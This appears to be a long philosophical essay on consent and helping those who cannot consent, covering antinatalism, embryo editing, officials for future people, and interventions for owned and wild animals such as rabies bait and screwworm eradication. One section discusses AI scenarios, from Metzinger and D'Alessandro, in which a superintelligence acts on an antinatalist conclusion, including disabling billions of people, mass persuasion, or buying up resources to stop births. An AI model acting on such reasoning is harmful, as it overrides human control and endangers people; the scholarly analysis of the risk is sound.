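Ann did not agree to live to 40, and Beth would not have agreed to live to 80. Antinatalists hold that it is always, or almost always, wrong to have children, and some of them argue from consent. Singh (2018), in *The Hypothetical Consent Objection to Anti-Natalism*, develops such an argument from Shiffrin's distinction between preventing harm and conferring a pure benefit:

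1. Nobody may seriously harm a person without her consent except to spare her a greater harm.
2. Creating a child exposes her to serious harms, including pain, illness and death.
3. It does not spare her a greater harm, because a child who is never conceived suffers nothing.
4. She cannot consent beforehand.
5. So it is wrong to create her.

Shiffrin thinks procreation is morally problematic but can be permissible if parents commit themselves to sharing or relieving the burdens their child will face. Singh doubts that this commitment is enough, since promising to pay for an injury does not normally make it permissible to cause it. Singh also rejects the reply that the child would have agreed, arguing that presumed agreement can justify harming someone to rescue them but not to give them a pure benefit.

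In a related defence, Parfit said that if someone told him his mother had violated a right of his by conceiving him, he would waive the right because he was glad to exist. The philosopher David Velleman answers that a child who is glad to be born has not given up her claim to a decent start in life. Her gladness is also only weak evidence that the decision was right, like the gratitude of patients who survive a risky treatment.

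One answer to the consent argument is that there is nobody to wrong before conception. David Heyd defends a strong form of this view, on which creating someone can never wrong her, however terrible her life. Pruss (2026), in *Antinatalism and proxy consent*, gives a counterexample to the general claim that people who do not exist yet cannot be wronged. Someone builds a robot that will lie dormant for 25 years, then seize a random 20-year-old and forcibly operate on her face. Building it violates the autonomy of someone not yet conceived. She would have existed without the robot, so the example is closer to the buried glass than to procreation. But Kavka's slave child suggests that creating someone can wrong her too, so this answer does not clear parents of wronging their children.

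Another answer is that a child who does not yet exist can no more refuse life than consent to it. If creating her without asking is a problem, leaving her uncreated without asking seems to be one too. The antinatalist can reply that a rescuer who ignores the unconscious stranger leaves him to die, while a couple who stay childless leave nobody worse off. This is a good reply, but it moves the argument from consent to harm. The claim is now that creating a child is risky for her and not creating her is safe, which would matter just as much if consent were irrelevant.

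Pruss suggests that parents can consent for the child. They may agree to have a child's gangrenous leg amputated, which will affect her whole adult life, and they could sign the consent form before conceiving her. An antinatalist might say that parents can consent only for the years before their child is competent. Pruss replies that this would absurdly allow a couple to have a child if they learned that any child of theirs would die painlessly at four, but not if the child would grow up.

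This comparison is difficult because a surgeon proposes the amputation and the parents decide whether to accept it, whereas parents who decide to have a child do both. A helper who appointed itself the patient's proxy would deserve little trust, and parents who want a baby are hardly neutral either.

Creating someone does not seem to require her consent or a substitute for it. Someone who refuses an offer can carry on as she was, which is not possible for a person who does not exist. The couple still need to expect that their child will have a good life, and to look after her once she is born. These requirements rule out the slave contract but allow most parents to have children. Magnusson (2026), in *On the Consent-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism*, finds the usual replies, including the appeals to hypothetical consent and to parents' later care, less persuasive than they first appear, and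 thinks the argument remains a serious challenge. It does for anyone who shares Shiffrin's view that a large benefit can almost never justify a harm, but this first step of the argument is the problem, because it would also forbid parents from taking their children skiing.

### A superintelligence that recommends no more births

In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (2017), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger imagines a superintelligence that reaches the antinatalist conclusion out of kindness. It knows more than all of humanity, reasons better about ethics and fully respects human interests. It discovers that conscious creatures suffer much more than they realise, and that evolution has given them an "existence bias", which makes them cling to life whether or not it is good for them. It also finds that people already care more about relieving suffering than about making happy people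 happier. It concludes that it would be best for all future conscious beings on Earth never to exist, and decides to act on that conclusion.

Metzinger wants to show that a machine could come to oppose new births without any technical fault or hostile goal. He says this is not a prediction, and he does not assign the scenario a probability. He admits that the scenario's premise about suffering may be false, or that a superintelligence might make it false by helping people change how their minds work so that they suffer less. He expects humans would go to war with such a machine rather than accept its advice.

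Even if the machine is right about suffering, one step in its reasoning is doubtful. It reasons that "no entity can suffer from its own non-existence", but for the same reason no entity can enjoy it. So never existing cannot be in future people's interest, at least in the ordinary sense that recovery is in a patient's interest. The machine could still say that a world without suffering would be impersonally better, but then it would not be acting for anyone's sake.

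An AI might reach the dangerous conclusion that people should stop having children even if it thinks most lives are happy. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, examines what might happen if engineers gave a powerful AI ordinary moral rules against harming people. Many philosophers think the reasons against harming someone are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting her. If so, creating a child is wrong unless the good in her life will dramatically exceed the bad, and an ordinary happy life may not meet that standard.

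Such an AI might refuse to help create new people. But if it expected humans to use it, or a later version of it, to fill the galaxy with new minds, it might see stopping them as a way to prevent its own future wrongs. D'Alessandro points out that disabling about ten billion people could then look like a small wrong compared with helping to create 10²³. Adding a rule against harming humans does not easily solve the problem, since almost any action has some chance of causing serious harm, and a rule against every such action would leave the AI unable to act. He concludes that when a catastrophe is possible, engineers should care more about making an AI safe than making it moral.

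An offers-only rule would stop the AI from killing or sterilising anyone, but it would not rule out everything D'Alessandro describes. A superhumanly persuasive AI might need to convince only a few leaders. It might also buy up much of what civilisation runs on and refuse to sell at prices families could afford, so that people stopped having children without being forced. Declining to sell is not coercion on most accounts, so a rule about offers needs some limit on how much the AI may own and how persuasive it may be.

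Rules against causing harm can also lead to paralysis. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill point out that if even small acts change who will be born, anyone who acts helps to cause everything those people will suffer. Someone with much stronger reasons to avoid causing harm than to do good should then do as little as possible. They present this as an objection to such rules. D'Alessandro favours Charlotte Unruh's answer, that the special reason against causing harm applies only to acts that raise somebody's expected risk of harm. The helper that stopped a woman in the street changed which child she had but did not make any child's life more dangerous, so it may go on making offers.

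### Parents who edit an embryo

The couple could also have the disease corrected in an embryo. Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, and later generations inherit the change. The parents are then deciding for their child and for descendants they will never meet.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. Their father had the virus, but doctors could already prevent him from passing it on, so the girls faced the risks of editing for little medical benefit. Their parents had consented, but the consent form described the work as an AIDS vaccine project, and a proxy's consent means little when the person seeking it has misdescribed the procedure. A court later sentenced He to three years in prison.

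In March 2019 a group of scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, called for a moratorium of perhaps five years on making gene-edited children. In May 2025 three organisations representing cell and gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium. Neither call is legally binding, but since 2015 the US Congress has forbidden the Food and Drug Administration to consider applications for trials involving gene-edited embryos, and many other countries ban the practice outright.

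Companies have started working on embryo editing anyway. In 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced a start-up, later called Manhattan Genomics, to correct disease-causing genes in embryos. Another company, Preventive, led by the gene-editing scientist Lucas Harrington, said the same year that it had raised about $30 million. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive's backers included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and that the company had looked at working in the United Arab Emirates. Preventive says it is studying whether editing can be made safe and will not try to start a pregnancy until it knows.

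Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease do not need gene editing, because a clinic can test several embryos and transfer a healthy one. Testing leads to a different child being born, like waiting for Beth. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that, for the foreseeable future, editing will in practice do the same, even though it seems to help a particular child, like the injection for Ann. Clinics would create and edit several embryos and pick the best, so the child born would probably never have existed without the editing programme.

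If Sparrow is right, a company whose editing damaged a child could argue that she has no complaint because without the editing she would not exist. The same argument defeated most wrongful life claims, but no legislature should accept it. The company knew that some child would bear the risk, and it could have tested its methods for longer. The law can fine the company and make it pay for her care, whether it wronged her or acted wrongly without wronging anyone.

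The moratorium is easier to defend because there is often an alternative that does not alter later generations. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, who had a rare and often fatal liver disorder, with a gene-editing drug made for him alone. It was designed to change his liver cells, not his reproductive cells. If a helper could do this for every child with a genetic disease, each patient would already exist and have parents to decide for them, and the patient's own children could later accept or refuse the treatment.

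### Officials who speak for future people

The people who will live beside a nuclear waste store in 500 years have no parents alive today to speak for them, as children usually do. A few governments have appointed someone to represent future people.

The best-known public office representing future people is the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, created by the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015. The Act requires Welsh public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. The Commissioner can advise them, review how well they do this and make recommendations. A public body must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless it has good reason not to, and must publish its response. The Commissioner cannot veto decisions or impose fines.

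The first Commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a £1.4 billion motorway across wetlands near Newport. In 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the road, although a planning inspector had recommended it. He cited the cost and gave the environmental damage more weight than the inspector had. Howe probably made the decision easier to defend, but he might have rejected the road on cost alone. Campaigners who tried to use the Act in court to save a school had less success. The judge described the Act's duty as "deliberately vague, general and aspirational".

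Israel gave its commissioner more power. From 2001, the Commissioner for Future Generations in the Knesset, Israel's parliament, could ask for time to give an opinion on a bill, which in practice could delay it. Members complained about the cost and the interference, left the post empty after 2006 and later abolished it. Future people could not vote to keep the post, so a representative for them may last longer if it has less power to interfere with current lawmakers.

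In September 2024 the members of the United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, which promises to take account of people who do not yet exist. It is not legally binding and creates no office that can refuse anything on their behalf. It notes a proposal for a special envoy and plans a review meeting in the General Assembly session that begins in 2028. Campaigners can quote it, but so far it is hard to point to a government decision that has changed because of it.

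Such a proxy cannot use substituted judgment, because there is no settled group of people whose wishes it could discover. Building the Newport motorway would have changed who met whom and so, eventually, which people the Commissioner was speaking for. She can still base her decisions on what almost anyone will need, such as clean water, a tolerable climate and working institutions. She has no comparable basis for deciding whether future Welsh people would rather be religious or irreligious, or have better memories. A helper with a cure for river pollution could reasonably take her support as a good sign. If the helper wanted to rewrite the genes of everyone in Wales, her agreement would do very little to justify it, and the helper would still have to ask each person living there now.

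## Animals, owned and wild

A child born in Wales in fifty years will eventually be able to speak for herself, but a sick fox or dog never will. The dog, however, usually has an owner whom the helper can ask.

### The owner's answer

Suppose the helper's injection would also cure a dog whose owner has brought it to the vet. The owner is the dog's proxy, but he also pays the bill, and the dog is legally his property.

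Unlike a mother who would lose wages by accepting a cure for her daughter, an animal's owner can avoid the expense of treatment by having the animal killed. In England and Wales, an owner may have even a healthy dog put down for almost any reason, as long as it is done humanely. A vet may refuse, but the owner can ask another.

The law limits what an owner may do while the dog is alive. Under the Animal Welfare Act 2006, people commit an offence if they cause an animal in their care unnecessary suffering, or fail to take reasonable steps to protect it from pain, injury and disease. If a dog is suffering, a police officer or official inspector may act at once to relieve it, and may take the dog away if a vet certifies that this is needed. A court can then order treatment or give the dog to somebody else.

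A vet has much less power on her own. She must be ready to give first aid and pain relief in an emergency, but she generally needs the owner's consent to operate. The profession's regulator accepts that a vet may have to put an animal down without that consent if its condition is so bad that it should die without delay. The regulator wants a second vet to endorse the decision.

So the threshold for overruling an owner differs from Diekema's threshold for overruling a parent. The clearest reason to overrule a parent is that the child will otherwise die. The law allows an owner to be overruled to stop an animal's suffering, and it accepts a painless death as a way to stop it. An owner can legally turn down a £5,000 operation for his dog and ask for a lethal injection instead, but he breaks the law if he refuses both and leaves the dog in pain.

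Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka think domesticated animals should be fellow citizens, which would bring the two thresholds much closer together. In *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns* (2013), they argue that these animals have a right to public health care because people brought them into human society. The philosopher Alasdair Cochrane had suggested that owned animals have a weaker claim to public money than wild ones, since their owners are already responsible for them. Donaldson and Kymlicka answer that nobody thinks having parents weakens a child's claim to a doctor. They think that if caregivers fail, the state should step in for a dog as it would for a child.

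The most common reason for refusing to treat a sick dog is the cost, and a helper with a free cure removes it. If the owner still refuses, the helper can offer to buy the dog. Offering to buy the five-year-old from her mother would be monstrous, but present law, which protects the dog so poorly, also lets its owner sell it in an afternoon. However, a helper who pays well for sick dogs gives people a reason to take poor care of their dogs. The helper should therefore pay little or nothing, and rely on the owner's wish to be rid of the expense.

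### Leaving wild animals alone

Farmers, hunters and wildlife agencies make decisions about foxes, and some of them shoot foxes, but none has the authority to give or refuse consent for a fox.

Donaldson and Kymlicka think wild animals should count as sovereign communities living on their own territory. They see sovereignty as a tool for protecting a way of life in a particular place from invaders and colonisers, and they don't claim that animals have anything like a parliament. Wild animals may need this protection even more than people do, because a swift fox adapted to Saskatchewan's short-grass prairie cannot simply live elsewhere. The territory belongs to all the animals in a habitat together, including those that eat each other, since they all depend on it. Humans would have to stop extending roads, mines and towns into wild land, and stop polluting it.

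Outsiders may still help a sovereign community, within limits. They may free a trapped deer or stop a plague that threatens a whole ecosystem, and they should run refuges for animals that human activity has injured. But they should not try to abolish hunger or predation. Donaldson and Kymlicka say this would turn nature into a zoo, with each species in its own enclosure and managers controlling its food, movements and breeding.

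They compare the case to murder rates, which are almost a hundred times higher in some countries than in others. Nobody thinks Japan has the right to take over Honduras to make Hondurans safer, partly because people have an interest in running their own lives, even if that is more dangerous. Wild animals seem to have a similar interest. Many avoid humans, and captive ones may still try to escape or attack their keepers after years of care.

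### The animals that die young

The philosopher Oscar Horta thinks this picture comes from imagining healthy adult mammals. He points out in *Zoopolis, Intervention, and the State of Nature* (2013) that in a population of stable size, each parent leaves on average only one offspring that survives to replace it. A pair of foxes that had four litters of five cubs would therefore lose about 18 of the 20, and a pair of fish that produced a million young would lose all but two.

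Foxes look after their cubs, but most animals, including most fish, amphibians and invertebrates, have very large numbers of young and do little or nothing for them. Nearly all of these young starve or are eaten soon after they hatch. Horta concludes that the typical life of a sentient wild animal contains much more suffering than enjoyment. He thinks that if wild animals live in states at all, these are failed states, and they have no better past to restore.

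Horta therefore sees no good reason to limit help as much as Donaldson and Kymlicka do. They would let people vaccinate an animal population against a lethal epidemic, but not supply it with food and contraceptives to prevent starvation, even if this did no harm. Horta argues that invaders such as Nazi Germany are a poor comparison for helpers who seek nothing for themselves, because the invaders took over other countries for their own benefit. He also argues that although children need some risk in their lives, any adult would pull a child out of a river full of crocodiles.

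Horta answers the objection that wild animals resist help by saying that they would accept it if they understood its purpose. This argument, which again relies on hypothetical consent, is convincing for a trapped dog that plainly wants to live and has to put up with a few minutes of fear, but much less helpful for deciding whether a fish would accept a redesigned ocean.

Kyle Johannsen, another philosopher who favours intervention, answered the worry about zoos in a 2017 article on animals that have many young. He argued that people should intervene only as far as their understanding of ecosystems allows. But he thought that, with enough research, gene editing might one day reduce suffering in the wild without permanently restricting the animals' freedom.

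### Self-government for a fish that lives a day

Horta's claim about early deaths is hard to dispute, but what it implies about suffering depends on when a young animal begins to feel anything. Suppose that of a million young fish, all but two live for one day, and the two survivors live for five years. The fish that died young lived nearly a million days in total, and the survivors lived about 3,650. Almost all the experience in that family belongs to the fish that died young if day-old fish can feel anything, and to the two survivors, whose lives may be hard but are much longer, if they can't. Nobody can yet say with confidence whether day-old fish can feel, and the answer probably differs between species.

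Donaldson and Kymlicka concede that many of these animals have little chance of a flourishing life in which they make their own choices. They argue that sovereignty still protects such animals from people, because a short-lived animal is no better off if a bulldozer kills it. They also argue that rescuing these animals on a large scale would destroy the freedom of others that do live well.

Self-government means nothing to a fish that lives for a day, though it may matter a good deal to a wolf, which chooses where to go and whom to live with. Sovereignty for wild animals is supposed to keep out both developers and helpers, but only the case for keeping out helpers depends on the animals governing themselves. *Wild Animal Protectorates* (Hooley, 2022) rejects the sovereignty model and argues that human states should treat wild animals as living in protectorates, partly because states must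 stop their own citizens from harming them. States can protect a reef in this way whether or not its fish govern themselves.

Horta's argument therefore removes much of the case against helping wild animals, but not the case against bulldozing their habitat. The remaining objection to helping is that the wolf and the short-lived animals share a habitat, so a helper who redesigns it for some of them changes it for all of them. For now this matters less, because Horta recommends research, along with the vaccination, emergency feeding and rescue that Donaldson and Kymlicka already accept. The two sides would disagree far more if a helper could rebuild an ecosystem next year.

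### Vaccine in bait

Wild foxes can be vaccinated against rabies with bait, so nobody has to catch and inject them. According to *Current Status of Rabies and Its Eradication in Eastern and Southeastern Europe*, the bait is normally a plastic sachet of weakened live virus inside a coating that attracts foxes. Aircraft drop it in spring and autumn, usually at 20 to 25 baits per square kilometre. When a fox bites through the sachet, the liquid reaches the lining of its mouth and makes the fox immune.

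Governments first tried killing foxes. *The elimination of fox rabies from Europe* (Freuling, Hampson and colleagues, 2013) reports that this had little success and probably made matters worse, because it broke up the foxes' social groups and brought more of them into contact. Switzerland ran the first field trial of vaccine bait in 1978. Between then and 2010, animal rabies cases reported in Europe fell from 17,202 to 7,581 a year, and nine countries eliminated fox rabies. Within the European Union, cases fell from more than 1,500 in 2010 to eight in 2018, according to *Zero Endemic Cases of Wildlife Rabies*.

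Romania has since had rabies outbreaks after its baiting flights stopped. A veterinary official told Știrile ProTV, in *Alertă de rabie în România*, that there had been no baiting since 2024, and the country has now resumed it after 102 cases. Centrum.cz's *Vzteklina zmizela z Čech díky ampulkám v liščích návnadách* (2026) counts 101 Romanian outbreaks from January to mid-October 2026, compared with eight in Poland and five in Hungary, where ANSES, the French health agency, in *Rage*, credits vaccination with bringing the virus under control. The comparison is imperfect because infected animals also cross from Ukraine and Moldova in differing numbers. But cubs are born without immunity, so protection is bound to fade within a few seasons once baiting stops. Freuling and colleagues found that after cases had fallen by 90 per cent, countries typically needed 11 more campaigns to reach zero,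 which takes more than five years at two a year.

Vaccine bait resembles an offer in that a fox can leave it alone, but a fox that eats it accepts only the food. In Hungary, more than three-quarters of foxes in the baited areas take the bait, according to Infostart's *Kis Vuk, nagy veszély* (2026). A competent adult would have a serious complaint if a helper hid a vaccine in her sandwich, even if she enjoyed the sandwich. The fox has no such complaint, because it has no authority over its medical treatment that the helper could bypass. For the same reason, its eating the bait does not count as permission. The main advantage of bait is that it spares the fox trapping and handling, which it would certainly resist.

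Anyone who insists on actual consent without exceptions has to forbid the bait. The more plausible strict view allows it, because it prevents a fatal disease and does the fox almost no harm. The waiting view doesn't help, because a fox will never be able to consent. The proxy view requires someone to decide on the fox's behalf, and the veterinary authorities are poor candidates. They are mainly protecting people, dogs and livestock, and the Hungarian authority checks its results by testing foxes that hunters have shot. Hypothetical consent supports the bait but adds little, since a fox that understood rabies would want to avoid it for the same reasons that make it bad for the fox. The trustee view permits the bait most easily, because the fox benefits greatly whatever the authorities' motives.

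### A fly that eats living flesh

The New World screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals. Its larvae eat the living flesh, which can kill the animal. The United States declared it eradicated in 1966. It returned in large outbreaks in the 1970s, but continued eradication work eventually pushed it south as far as Panama. In 2023 it began spreading north again, and on 3 June 2026 APHIS's *USDA Confirms Presence of New World Screwworm in the United States* announced that a three-week-old calf in Texas had larvae around its navel. By 29 November there had been 191 infestations in three states, 104 of them that month, according to KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026). Two were in elk, and most of the rest were in livestock and pets. Wild animals probably suffer from it far more often than these figures suggest, because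 hardly anyone examines them the way ranchers examine their calves.

The remedy is to breed flies in a factory, sterilise them with radiation and drop them from aeroplanes. A wild female that mates with a sterile male produces no living young. Suppose a wild population left alone would multiply by *g* each generation, and there are *s* sterile males for every wild male. If the females can't tell them apart, only one mating in 1 + *s* is fertile, so the population multiplies by *g*/(1 + *s*). It shrinks only if *s* is greater than *g* − 1.

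If *g* is 5 and there are a million wild males, releasing nine million sterile ones halves the population. A second release of the same size cuts the number of wild males to about 130,000, and a third cuts it to fewer than 10,000, because the sterile males outnumber the wild ones by more each time. But if the same nine million are spread over an area with three million wild males, *s* is only 3 and the population still grows. This is roughly the problem in the south-western United States. Texas Public Radio's *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (2026) reports that factories in Panama and Mexico produce about 200 million sterile flies a week, too few for the area now infested. A new factory in Texas should open in April.

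The helper never touches the deer it protects, so none of the five views objects on the deer's behalf. It is harder to say what the helper may do to the flies. If flies feel nothing, they have no interests that any of the views could protect. If they do feel something, sterile releases still do very little to the wild flies already alive. The releases prevent the next generation, and larvae that never exist lose nothing by this, but the factory flies do have to be irradiated.

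Newer methods would do more. Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Deliberate extinction by genome modification*, describe a modified strain whose female larvae die unless they get an antibiotic. Fertile males released from this strain would pass the trait into the wild population, where it would kill female larvae. Attaching the trait to a gene drive would carry it through many generations and might make the species extinct everywhere.

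The strict view's exception for rescue does not cover killing a larva to save a deer, because it only lets a helper harm someone to save that same individual. The better justification is defence of others. The larva is not to blame, but it is eating the deer alive, and unlike a neighbour with measles, it cannot agree to keep away from those it would harm. Hypothetical consent does not justify killing it, because a larva that understood its position would want to go on eating. It also has no proxy and will never be able to answer for itself. A trustee would have to compare hundreds of larvae in a single wound with one deer. The deer should probably win, since it can certainly suffer and the larvae may not be able to, but the trustee would have to judge how much the animals feel as well as how many there are.

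None of the views is about species as such. A species cannot suffer or refuse anything, so someone who thinks it wrong to wipe out the screwworm needs a reason unrelated to consent. Kaebnick and colleagues consider the possibilities that the species has value in itself and that it does useful things such as keeping deer numbers down. They note that its disappearance from North and Central America caused no known serious environmental damage, and most of them find the case for complete extinction compelling. They think such cases are extremely rare. With malaria, for example, they would rather eliminate the parasite than the mosquitoes that carry it. They would normally give local people the main say over releasing modified organisms, but total extinction of the screwworm also concerns people who live far from it.

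Donaldson and Kymlicka's position is harder to apply. They allow people to stop a plague, but they also want to protect the conditions that wild animals have adapted to, which in South America include the screwworm. Releases in Texas, which had been free of the fly for decades before this outbreak, seem much easier to defend as restoring earlier conditions.

### The fox and the voles

If screwworm does keep deer numbers down, saving deer from it may cause more of them to starve. Curing the fox has a similar drawback. If a healthy fox eats three voles a day, the helper's injection will lead to the deaths of more than a thousand voles a year.

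If helping required the agreement of everyone affected, each vole that a sick fox would later eat could veto curing the fox, and the fox could veto any plan to protect the voles. If this rule applies only to what the helper does, it forbids ever helping a predator or its prey, and foxes go on eating voles although no vole ever agreed to that. If the rule also applies to what the helper fails to do, it forbids both curing the fox and leaving it to die, so the helper has no permissible option.

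People who lose from a decision will often agree to it if they are compensated. A factory can pay its neighbours to put up with the noise, but nobody can compensate a vole for being eaten by a fox. The helper might feed the fox on meat grown without animals, but then the voles would multiply until they ran out of food, unless the helper gave them contraceptives. Each remedy also affects other animals that could object, so the helper would have to consider the owls that live on voles and the animals that depend on the grass voles eat.

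Moret proposes an AI that would act on what all sentient beings would want on reflection. Such an AI could avoid the veto by combining their wishes, but its designers would have to decide how to weigh the wishes of one fox against those of a thousand voles.

Under a more workable rule, the helper needs agreement, or a substitute for it, only from those it acts on directly. A surgeon who saves a man's life does not consult the chickens the man will later eat. Harm to the chickens may still matter and be weighed, but it does not give them a veto. Under that rule the helper may cure the fox. This harms the voles less than the figures suggest, because if the fox died, another would probably move into its territory and eat them instead. That reasoning does not apply to distributing rabies vaccine bait across half a continent. If doing so leaves more foxes alive everywhere, more voles will die,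 and a helper that claims to act for the good of animals has to count those deaths.
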